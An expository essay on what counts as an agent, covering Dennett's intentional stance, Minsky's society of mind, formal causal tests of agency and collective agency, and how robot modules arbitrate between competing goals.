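# Agency inside one AI system and coordination among agents and people

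## What an agent is and where agents can be found

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Read broadly, this definition covers nearly everything, because any two things in causal contact act on each other. Philosophers therefore usually keep the word for beings that act intentionally, while engineers apply it to any program that takes in information and picks actions. A working definition for both is that an agent is a system whose behaviour one can usefully explain by the goals it pursues and the information it acts on. This sets no limit on size, so an animal can be an agent, and perhaps so can a part of an animal or a team of machines and people.

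A battery-powered floor-cleaning robot might have two modules that share one set of wheels, where a module is any working part, whether or not it is an agent. The charging module reads the battery gauge and sends a signal to drive to the dock in the hall, which strengthens as the charge falls. The cleaning module reads a map of the dirt and sends a signal to drive to the dirtiest patch, which is in the kitchen, but the robot cannot drive in both directions at once.

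Two robots, each with its own sensors, motors and program, carry a table through a doorway. Neither can lift the table alone, and if one walks while the other stands still, the table falls. If a person replaces one of the robots, no programmer has written her half of the plan. She can talk, change her mind halfway across the room, or glance at the door and expect the robot to take the hint.

All of these cases raise the questions of which level has an agent and what makes many parts act as one. The cleaning robot as a whole is a natural candidate for an agent, but it is doubtful that its modules are agents. With the table, each carrier is the natural candidate and the pair is doubtful. Some philosophers, though, hold that a group can itself be an agent, and others that two carriers need only a shared intention, which means intending to do something together.

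### Beliefs, desires and action

The usual philosophical account of action goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. Both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and both adopted Aristotle's idea of a practical syllogism, in which the major premise gives the agent's goal and the minor premise gives the agent's view of how to reach it. The person at the table wants to move it to the next room and believes that lifting her end and walking will get it there, so she lifts and walks. Anyone who knows her desire and belief can understand why she does so.

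Davidson added a claim about causes. On what philosophers now call the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action only if mental states that make sense of it also cause it in the right way. The last condition rules out some accidents. Suppose a man carrying a table wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused the table to fall, but he did not drop it intentionally. Nobody has found a statement of "the right way" that all sides accept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks this as the theory's most serious problem.

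Most philosophers of action have also given up the idea that an intention is just a desire plus a belief. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct role in long-term planning. For example, someone carrying a load with a partner stops comparing doors once she has settled on the left-hand one, and works out the rest of the route from there. Her partner can plan around that settled intention much more safely than around her wishes.

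Another worry is that the theory requires too much of agents. Most of its defenders take beliefs and desires to be inner states that represent the world, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have them. Yet many simple organisms seem to act without such states, and a bare drive sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would. One response is to treat the standard theory as an account of intentional agency only and accept that there are more basic kinds of agency. Another is to stop requiring particular inner states.

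### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the second way. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of and the forces acting on it. A cook does this in a modest way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but the method fails if something, such as extreme cold, stops the clock from working as designed.

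The intentional stance is the strategy of treating a system as a rational agent in order to predict its behavior. One works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Under Dennett's rules, one attributes to the system a belief in every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. One also attributes basic desires (for people, such things as survival, food and comfort) and a desire for whatever the system believes to be a good means to satisfying them. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs, as when a man believes a falsehood because someone he rightly thinks clever told it to him. One begins by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the facts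 require.

The cleaning robot's purpose is to clean the floor. Its battery gauge reads 12 per cent, and its map shows that the dock is close by and the kitchen is still dirty. From this we can predict in a few seconds, without knowing anything about its two modules, that it will go to the dock and then to the kitchen.

Dennett acknowledged that the intentional stance can be applied to anything, but argued that it does not always add predictive power. The lectern he was speaking from could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. This description predicts nothing new, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its "beliefs" to fit. The stance is useful when it narrows the possibilities. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. The stance will not predict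 a stock trader's exact orders, but it may make us nearly certain that she will not buy utilities today.

Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles up. They would see us as an engineer sees a thermostat, and our beliefs would then seem to exist only for observers too limited to do the physics. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond in about the same way to any of them. Someone who sees only the particles does not see what these events have in common. On his view, we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. He also conceded that when a person deceives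 herself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes.

Dennett thought that systems the intentional stance fits can differ in how much of a mind they have. One can credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, but they are barely about anything, because the same device with a different sensor and switch could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As the device gains eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy fuel, it becomes harder to find another setting in which it would work. The change is gradual, with no point at which real beliefs suddenly appear. By this measure, a charging module that compares one reading with a threshold is close to the thermostat, and the whole robot is some way above it. Formal tests of agency are meant to quantify these differences.

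The philosopher Leonard Dung accepts this as a minimum and argues that agency has more to it. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, places a system on five scales at once:

- goal-directedness, in its minimal form the tendency to seek out certain states and restore them after a disturbance;
- autonomy, the ability to start behaving without a prompt and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge;
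- efficacy, the ability to change the world without somebody else's help;
- planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to what is useful for later ends;
- intentionality, the ability to act for reasons.

A system can be high on one scale and low on another, so it may make no sense to ask which of two systems is "more" of an agent. The cleaning robot does reasonably well on the first three scales. But if its designer hard-wired the trip to the dock, Dung does not count that trip as planning, because the robot learned no part of it.

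The main dispute is over what an agent must have inside it. Most defenders of the standard theory say that a system has beliefs only if it contains the right representations. Dennett thought it beyond reasonable doubt that behaviour shows a pattern of beliefs and desires, but he thought it only a good bet that the brain contains a second pattern matching the first piece by piece, like sentences in an inner language. This distinction matters for any system with parts. One may predict the cleaning robot very well by saying that it wants to stay charged, but this alone does not show that some component inside it has that desire.

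### Explaining a person and explaining the person's parts

Philosophers of mind distinguish between personal and subpersonal explanations, a distinction Dennett introduced in 1969. Suppose a robot stops cleaning. A personal explanation is that it needed to recharge, and a subpersonal one is that at 12 per cent charge the charging signal became stronger than the cleaning signal. Both explanations are true. A standard illustration, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also uses, is Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory. A person can do mental arithmetic, and the model explains this by a loop that rehearses speech-like sounds, a sketchpad that handles visual information, and a central executive that coordinates the two and sorts relevant from irrelevant information.

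People rehearse and sort, and some philosophers think it is a mistake to say that a part of the brain does either. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker called this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, because a word that applies to a whole need not apply to its parts. Dennett answered that researchers had made a surprising empirical discovery that parts of the brain do things very like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness is close enough to justify extending the words. His answer seems right, but it makes each case depend on how close the likeness is, and it does not show that a part that "guesses" is an agent with goals.

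The opposite confusion is to look for one part of an agent that can stand in for the whole. David Velleman argued that a person can disown any of the ordinary desires that move her, so a theory of action must find some attitude she cannot disown. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which would then play the role of the agent. Alfred Mele objected that agents deliberate, decide and act, and that a desire does none of these things. He said the agent is simply the human being who acts.

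How the two kinds of explanation fit together is an open question. One proposal is to break each of a person's capacities into simpler capacities of parts, until only neural structures are left. Another is that steps of reasoning correspond to operations on symbols in the brain. Some philosophers, including John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, expect no scientific bridge between the two, because reasons concern how a rational being ought to think and mechanisms concern only what happens. A common criterion for attributing a capacity to the whole is that it is integrated into the whole's behaviour. For example, we credit someone with the belief that oranges are not green if she leaves them aside when asked for green fruit, even if she has never thought about it.

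### The society of mind and the homunculus objection

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, divided the mind into parts as far as he could. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he set out to build a mind from many small parts, "each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents, which can be confusing because they are modules in the vocabulary above. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency as any assembly of parts considered in terms of what it accomplishes as a unit. In *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), the computer scientist Push Singh compared such an agent to a subroutine or a simple data structure.

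Minsky and others tried to make a machine with a camera and a robotic arm build with children's blocks. The theory owes much to that work, and the book's running example is a child building with blocks. In the section *Hierarchies*, an agent named Builder does no physical work but switches on three other agents, Begin, Add and End. Add switches on Find, Put and Get, which rely on Move and Grasp, and the chain has to end at agents that move the arm and fingers. Whether Builder knows how to build depends on whether it is seen as an agency, which builds towers, or as an agent, which is only a switch and knows nothing. In *The World of Blocks*, Minsky compares this to a steering wheel, which a driver treats as a device for turning the car and a mechanic treats as one link in a train of shafts, gears and rods.

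Any theory of this type has to meet the homunculus objection. A homunculus, Latin for "little man", is an inner person used to explain what the outer person does. If I see because someone in my head watches a picture, we still have to explain how he sees, and a second little man inside the first would only postpone the question. Smaller minds can explain a mind only if the parts get simpler.

Dennett argued in 1978 that a theory can explain a mind by homunculi, or smaller agents inside it, without an infinite regress, as long as the homunculi get less clever at each level. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes the argument at length. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among parts such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers, which are plainly homunculi. She then divides each of these into smaller and less clever ones, until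 she reaches parts that need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers when told to. A machine can do that, so the regress ends there.

The reply protects only theories that complete the analysis. Labelling one module of a cleaning robot "decide what is best" does not yet explain anything, whereas a part that compares the strengths of two signals is already at Dennett's bottom level. The central executive in the memory model is a doubtful case, because sorting the relevant from the irrelevant is much of what we wanted to understand. Some critics reject the reply outright. In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami argues that neuroscientists themselves play the role of the little man when they read meaning into a neuron's signals, and that Dennett's analysis does not remove him.

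Dennett later changed this picture but kept the argument. He came to regret the word "committee" because it suggested an orderly bureaucracy. In a computer, no circuit risks running out of power, and a scheduler hands out processing time in a queue. Neurons, he now thought, compete for energy and raw materials, and the successful ones gain influence in their networks. They still cooperate, unlike cancer cells. He reported no experiment to support this view. If he is right, breaking an agent into simpler parts does not lead to parts that are indifferent to their own fate, and we also need to explain why the parts cooperate.

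### Policy, reward, utility and Nash equilibrium

Four technical terms make the questions about parts and wholes more exact. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each situation an action, or a probability for each available action. The probability of action a in situation s is written π(a | s). "Below 15 per cent charge, go to the dock; otherwise go to the dirtiest patch" is a complete policy for the cleaning robot.

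*Reward* is a number that a learning system receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. Designers often weight later rewards less, so the total becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each patch it cleans and loses 100 if its battery runs out. Docking earns no reward itself, but a well-trained robot will dock because that makes later cleaning possible. Dung counts this learned sensitivity to later reward as a minimal form of planning.

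*Utility* is a number that stands for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. Suppose the robot has 12 per cent battery left. Carrying on gives a 0.7 chance of finishing the kitchen (utility 10) and a 0.3 chance of getting stranded (utility −40), so its expected utility is 7 − 12 = −5. Docking gives a sure 6, so the robot should dock. Utility differs from reward, which is a training signal, and a system trained on reward need not calculate utility. It may have learned only which action tends to be rewarded in which situation. Dung adopts the term "habitual control" for this, and reserves the higher grade of goal-directedness for systems that work out the expected value of their actions from the outcomes.

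A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected utility by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. For example, the two table-carrying robots might have to choose between a wide door and a narrow one. Each gets 2 if both take the wide door, 1 if both take the narrow door, and 0 if they choose different doors. Both taking the wide door is an equilibrium. Both taking the narrow door is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each robot picks the wide door with probability 1/3 and has an expected utility of only 2/3. Both robots would prefer the wide door, but each one's best choice still depends on which door it expects the other to take.

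## Testing whether a part or a whole is an agent

Dennett's criterion, that a system is an agent if treating it as one helps us predict it, doesn't specify an experiment that would settle a doubtful case. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes one. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe also gets the best possible result, in a sense, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

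### The mouse and the cheese

In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it.

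A mouse that chooses to go right can find the cheese by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. The total probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that its probability of being on the right is only 0.1, the two totals swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if the cheese keeps its original probabilities but worse ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four.

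The test works only if the mouse can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine that the mouse plays many rounds and can adjust its rule between them. The experimenter changes the odds for all the rounds and waits until the mouse's behavior settles again. Secretly moving the cheese in a single round would not show whether the mouse is an agent, because even a perfectly rational mouse would go the usual way.

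The exact version of this test gives each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the mouse example, the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the slip probability, and the mechanism for whether it gets the cheese is the cheese's placement. The experimenter varies one mechanism, holds all the others fixed except the decision rule, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

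A change in the mouse's rule is not enough to show agency, since it might have nothing to do with the outcome. So the experimenter also cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its effects, making the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses. If the rule still changed with the placement of the cheese, the mouse could not be changing it in order to get the cheese. Another cut separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

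Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions, utilities and agents in a model, given five assumptions, two of which are demanding. Every agent must choose a best policy in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to change each mechanism at will, in a way the agents can learn about. A real animal or program that is an agent may still test negative because it did not notice the change, or noticed it and made a mistake.

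### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a device that cools. The thermostat will still turn the device on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But if its designers had known about the new device, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent.

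Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward). After training, engineers usually freeze the policy, and a frozen policy does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The training process does adapt, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues think the need to include a system's history shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

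The cleaning robot shows the difference between reacting and adapting. If its owner moves the dock to another room and the robot's map shows this, the robot drives to the new place, still following its old rule with a new input. If the dock stops supplying power, a robot with a hard-wired rule will drive there anyway each time its battery runs low. It fails the test even though "it wants to stay charged" predicts what it does on most days, so the test is stricter than the intentional stance.

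Language models are harder to classify. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use them, which suggests that they should fail the test like any other frozen policy. But what a language model does also depends on the conversation so far. Suppose a language model steers the cleaning robot by typing "left" and "right", and a user mentions that a repair has swapped the two motors. If the model then swaps its commands, it has responded to a change in what its actions do without being retrained. Kenton and colleagues consider people clear cases of agents, and note that it is easy to tell a person in words that her actions now have different consequences. A user can tell a language model in the same way.

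Whether this passes the test depends on what we take the policy to be. If the policy is the rule that leads from the current camera image to a command, the rule has changed, and the model passes without its training process. If the policy is the rule that leads from the entire conversation to a command, the weights fixed that rule in advance and the model has only received a new input. But on the second reading a mouse would fail too, since one could say that its brain at birth fixed how it would respond to any series of rounds. The first reading therefore seems better, but it allows a model to pass in some situations and fail in others. For example, a model that copes with swapped motors when a user tells it about them may not cope when it has to work this out from a series of wrong turns.

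### Judging by behaviour alone

Four years earlier, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had turned the intentional stance into a calculation that requires no interventions. An observer has a record of what went into a system and what came out, and compares two ways of describing it. A *device* description is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

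P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the recorded behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is its probability averaged over all the device descriptions. In the most general version, shorter descriptions get more weight in each average, so the question becomes which kind of description compresses the behaviour better.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

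Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's only possible goals were the balloons, and a device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. Running in circles and turning at every wall were both classified as the behaviour of a device, though an onlooker might say that the triangle turning at walls wanted to avoid them. A path that took 66 steps to reach its balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent's.

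In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. This counted as an agent's behaviour if the observer's model allowed for an occasional change of goal. Otherwise, a device was the more probable explanation for the same path. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out, all of these tests took place in small grids, so they show little about how the method would do with anything complicated.

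Kenton and colleagues have two criticisms of this approach. A system that makes a single left-or-right choice, like the mouse, leaves nothing to compress, because the plain description is already as short as it can be. Also, a method that looks only at what a system actually does may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock's behaviour happens to be the best for stopping water.

The two tests also disagree about frozen policies. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short, so they would treat the network as an agent. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the network is an agent only together with its training, because on its own it would keep playing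 for the old kind of win if someone changed the rules. The description "it wants to win" is therefore useful for predicting the network's next move in ordinary Go, but unreliable in a game with new rules.

### From several agents to one

Both tests start with a system whose boundaries someone has already chosen, but for a group, those boundaries are what we need to determine. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure has trouble with this. In a model where a person and a robot share one utility, the procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would presumably do the same with the two table-carrying robots, just because both want to get the table through the door.

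Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study groups directly in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They begin with a detailed model of the parts, in which each variable again has a mechanism. The mechanisms can respond to one another, as when each robot's policy depends on the other's. The model's solutions are the combinations of mechanisms in which all these responses are consistent with one another.

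Next they define an agent relative to a standard of rationality and a utility, which can be any function of the outcome. For every setting of the other mechanisms, the standard lists the policies that an agent with that utility could rationally adopt. Under the usual standard, *best response*, these are the policies with the highest expected utility. A decision rule counts as an agent if, in every setting, the policy it produces is on the list for that setting.

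The last step is to build a coarser model of the same situation. Each coarse variable stands for one or more detailed variables, no detailed variable belongs to two coarse ones, and some detailed variables may be left out. One translation, τ, turns detailed outcomes into coarse outcomes, and another, ω, turns interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the coarse ones. The coarse model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω can translate, carrying out y in the detailed model and translating the outcome with τ gives the same probabilities as carrying out ω(y) in the coarse model. A group is a collective agent when a valid coarse model has one agent in place of the group.

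An example in the paper has the same payoffs as the case of the two robots at the doors, where the robots do best if both take the wide door. If each robot has to pick a door without randomising, the detailed model has two solutions, one for each door. A single agent controlling both robots would always pick the wide door, so the coarse model has only one solution. The models do not match, so the robots are not one agent even though they have the same goal.

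The two robots would be one agent if each chose as if it were moving first and the other would then make the best reply. Both would then take the wide door, and the single-agent model would be valid. Jørgensen and colleagues call this standard *first mover rationality*. Under this account, a shared goal is not enough to make a group an agent. Whether it is one also depends largely on what its members assume about each other.

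### An actor and a critic

The same method solves a puzzle about actor-critic learners, a family of reinforcement learning systems. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest version, with a single action, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action the actor takes. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the prediction. Neither part maximises reward. The critic scores equally well for correctly predicting low and high rewards, and the actor responds only to the predictions.

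Suppose the learner controls a cleaning robot that can scrub or wait. The floor ends up clean with probability 0.8 if the robot scrubs and 0.2 if it waits. The robot gets its reward with probability 0.9 if the floor is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty. The best predictions are then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for scrubbing and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for waiting, so the actor scrubs. If a designer swaps the two reward probabilities to favour a dirty floor, the best predictions also swap and the actor waits. If the critic's predictions did not change, however, the actor would keep scrubbing and usually miss the reward.

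If we leave the critic out of the model and keep only the action, the floor and the reward, we get a coarser model in which the action always maximises expected reward, whatever probabilities we put in. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, which is why the whole learner counts as a single agent that maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues had already drawn the coarse model but had not shown why it was legitimate.

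If a safety analyst drew a diagram with the critic as the only agent, she would wrongly conclude from standard methods that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world. The system as a whole does act on the world to get reward. The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. A critic that is still learning makes errors, so the whole system maximises reward only approximately.

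### What fixed parts cannot do

Jørgensen and colleagues also give a condition under which no agent can appear at the higher level. They call an agent *non-trivial* if it behaves differently, given the same inputs, in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Their proposition concerns coarse models that are valid abstractions and in which every setting of a coarse mechanism corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model. A variable in such a model cannot be a non-trivial agent if

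- the mechanisms of all the parts behind it are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are;
- the translation never turns two different sets of detailed inputs to that variable into the same coarse input.

Parts that never adapt cannot form a whole that does. The condition on inputs is needed because a change in inputs can look like adaptation in a coarse model. For example, a robot might have a fixed rule to turn left on tiles and right on carpet, while a coarse model records only that the robot is on a floor. If the owner covers most of the tiles with carpet, the robot will turn right more often "on the floor". It will look as if it has a new policy, although its rule hasn't changed.

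The proposition applies to a team of programs with frozen policies, but not to a team in which one program is still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help check that AI systems set up to argue against each other are not pursuing a common goal. If the systems are language models, though, we first have to decide whether adapting within a conversation counts as changing a policy.

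### Countries as agents

A single-agent model will rarely fit a real group exactly, so it makes sense to ask how closely it fits. Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is her own country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. She benefits from some pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and suffers from the total. The experimenters then lowered a for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

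In the detailed model, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens. The coarse model has only five players, the countries, and each has a utility of the same form as a citizen's. The experimenters trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into new preferences for the countries. They then tested the coarse model's predictions on 500 further changes and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

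They did this for three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The errors below are average errors in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries.

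| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The VCG result is less impressive than it looks because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a country utility of exactly the form that the coarse model assumes. An exact fit was therefore possible from the start, and the small error comes from the estimation. Median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed that it would work. With a random dictator, a country acts on one person's consistent preferences in each vote, but that person may change from vote to vote, so the country has no stable goal to find. Even here, the result shows only that this network failed to learn a good translation, and a better one might exist.

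All the figures come from one invented population, and the experimenters chose its preference ranges by hand. They also assumed that their changes would affect only one of the two quantities that describe each country, which they knew to be true only under VCG. They offer the simulation as a proof of concept, and it is not evidence that real countries behave like agents.

### Empty goals and chosen frames

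We can always find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. If the system's utility is the same whatever happens, then anything it does is a best response. A rock, for example, maximises this utility by lying still. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a description makes no false predictions, but also no substantial ones. Their definition of a non-trivial agent excludes the rock because the rock never changes its behaviour.

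That definition still counts some things as agents that are not. A door hinge that rusts in a damp climate moves less under the same push than it would in a dry one. If we model the climate as one of the other mechanisms, the hinge meets the definition and counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. Kenton and colleagues' procedure handles this case better because it also checks whether a response disappears once the behaviour has no effects, and the hinge would still rust if its movement had none.

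Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, raise a more general problem. They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices, which together they call a reference frame. They take a standard definition of agency with four parts and find a choice behind each one:

- An agent has a boundary. A stick in someone's hand may belong to the person or to her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.
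- It is the source of its actions. Whether a causal model contains such a source depends on which variables the modeller put in.
- It has a goal. One can say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- It adapts. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

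Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. But Kenton and colleagues agree that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the thing an agent values, their procedure labels the direct causes of that thing as the agent's utilities. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure may label the decision's effects as decisions.

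Whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame, but I do not think this makes the choice of frame arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues call it. They also suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. We could draw a boundary around the mouse and the left half of the floor, but this would make the mouse's behaviour harder to follow.

A related objection is that agency is something observers attribute to a system rather than a property it has. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* interprets the intentional stance in roughly this way, holding that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent and that we can only describe how well an agent model fits it. But as Dennett insisted, the observer does not decide how well the model fits. Once we have chosen what to measure and what to change, whether the mouse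 turns left is a matter of fact. The objection does show that "is it an agent?" is an incomplete question until we specify which boundary we have drawn and which changes we expect the system to adapt to.

### Agents made of agents

A whole and its parts can meet these definitions at the same time. Some AI safety researchers have called for a theory of such cases, which they call *hierarchical agency*. They want to describe a company and its employees with the same kind of mathematical object, so that each can have its own beliefs and have goals concerning the other, as when a company tries to make its staff more loyal. They also want the theory to express how well a whole treats its parts, such as whether a person suppresses some of her conflicting drives or looks for a way to satisfy them all. They hope it will be as simple and general as game theory, which brought together scattered ideas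 about war, gambling and board games.

Jørgensen and colleagues use the same definition of an agent for a part and for a whole. In an actor-critic learner, for example, Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies the actor and the critic as two agents with different utilities, and by the abstraction argument the whole learner is an agent with a third utility. But these models describe parts that have already reached an equilibrium, not how they reached it. The coarse model also replaces the parts with the whole, so the two never appear in the same model, and it is hard to see how such models could represent a company's goals about its own employees.

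Most modules are arguably better seen as tools. A saw helps a carpenter reach her goal without having a goal itself, and treating it as if it had one doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. This view seems right about the cleaning robot's modules. The charging module will send the same signal at the same battery level even if the dock no longer works, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. On Orseau and colleagues' test, it is at best a borderline case like the thermostat, because the rule "signal more strongly as the charge falls" is about as short as any description of a goal.

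The reply does not work for every module. While an actor-critic learner is in training, its critic changes its predictions when the world changes, and the procedure traces those changes to the accuracy of the predictions. The critic is then a subagent, meaning that it is part of a larger agent and passes a test for agency itself. Once training stops, the predictions no longer change, and the critic is a tool.

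## How competing modules settle on one action

The cleaning robot has only one set of wheels, so it needs a rule for choosing between the dock and the kitchen, whether or not its modules are agents. Engineers call such a rule *arbitration*. It takes the modules' signals as input and outputs a single action. A module might send only the name of an action, or it might add a number for the action's value to that module.

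In most of the systems below, the number is an *action value*, or Q-value. Qᵢ(s, a) is module i's expected total discounted reward if the robot takes action a in situation s. Each module has its own reward. For example, the charging module might get reward only for docking, and the cleaning module only for cleaning.

### Fixed priority

The simplest rule is to rank the modules in advance and follow the highest-ranked one that is active. The cleaning robot's policy of docking below 15 per cent charge is such a rule, with charging ranked first.

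The best-known version is the *subsumption architecture*, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks developed in the 1980s. The designer starts with a complete controller for one simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, and then adds layers for wandering and exploring. Each layer links sensors to motors by itself, and all the layers run at once. A higher layer can block a signal in a lower one and substitute its own. If the higher layer breaks, the lower one keeps working, so a robot that can no longer explore will still avoid obstacles.

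A fixed ranking needs no numbers, so nobody has to decide how many clean patches a full battery is worth. But it doesn't account for how much is at stake. If charging ranks first, a robot at 14 per cent charge will drive past a dirty patch it could have cleaned in two seconds on its way to the dock.

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a fixed ranking of goals against other methods on a simulated house robot. The robot had to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to a plug to recharge. It gained 1 point for picking up dirt and 5 for putting out a fire, and it lost points for failures such as leaving a stranger unwatched. Humphrys wrote a program that attended to people only when there was no fire, and to dirt only when there were no fires or people. It scored 8.612 points per 100 steps. A single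 learner trained on the overall score reached 6.285, but three methods whose priorities changed with the situation did much better than both. Humphrys concluded that the best behaviour in this house follows no strict order, because the robot can partly satisfy one goal on its way to another.

### Winner takes all

One way to let priorities change is for each module to attach a strength to its favoured action and for the system to take the action with the greatest strength. The obvious strength to use is the module's highest Q-value. But the other modules then have no influence on that step, even if the chosen action is much worse by their own Q-values than the one they favoured.

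Suppose, using numbers from Humphrys, that the cleaning robot's direct route to the dock is worth 1.1 to the charging module and 0 to the cleaning module, while a detour past some dirt is worth 1 to the charging module and 0.9 to the cleaning module. The highest single value is 1.1, so the robot takes the direct route, even though the detour is worth only 0.1 less to the charging module.

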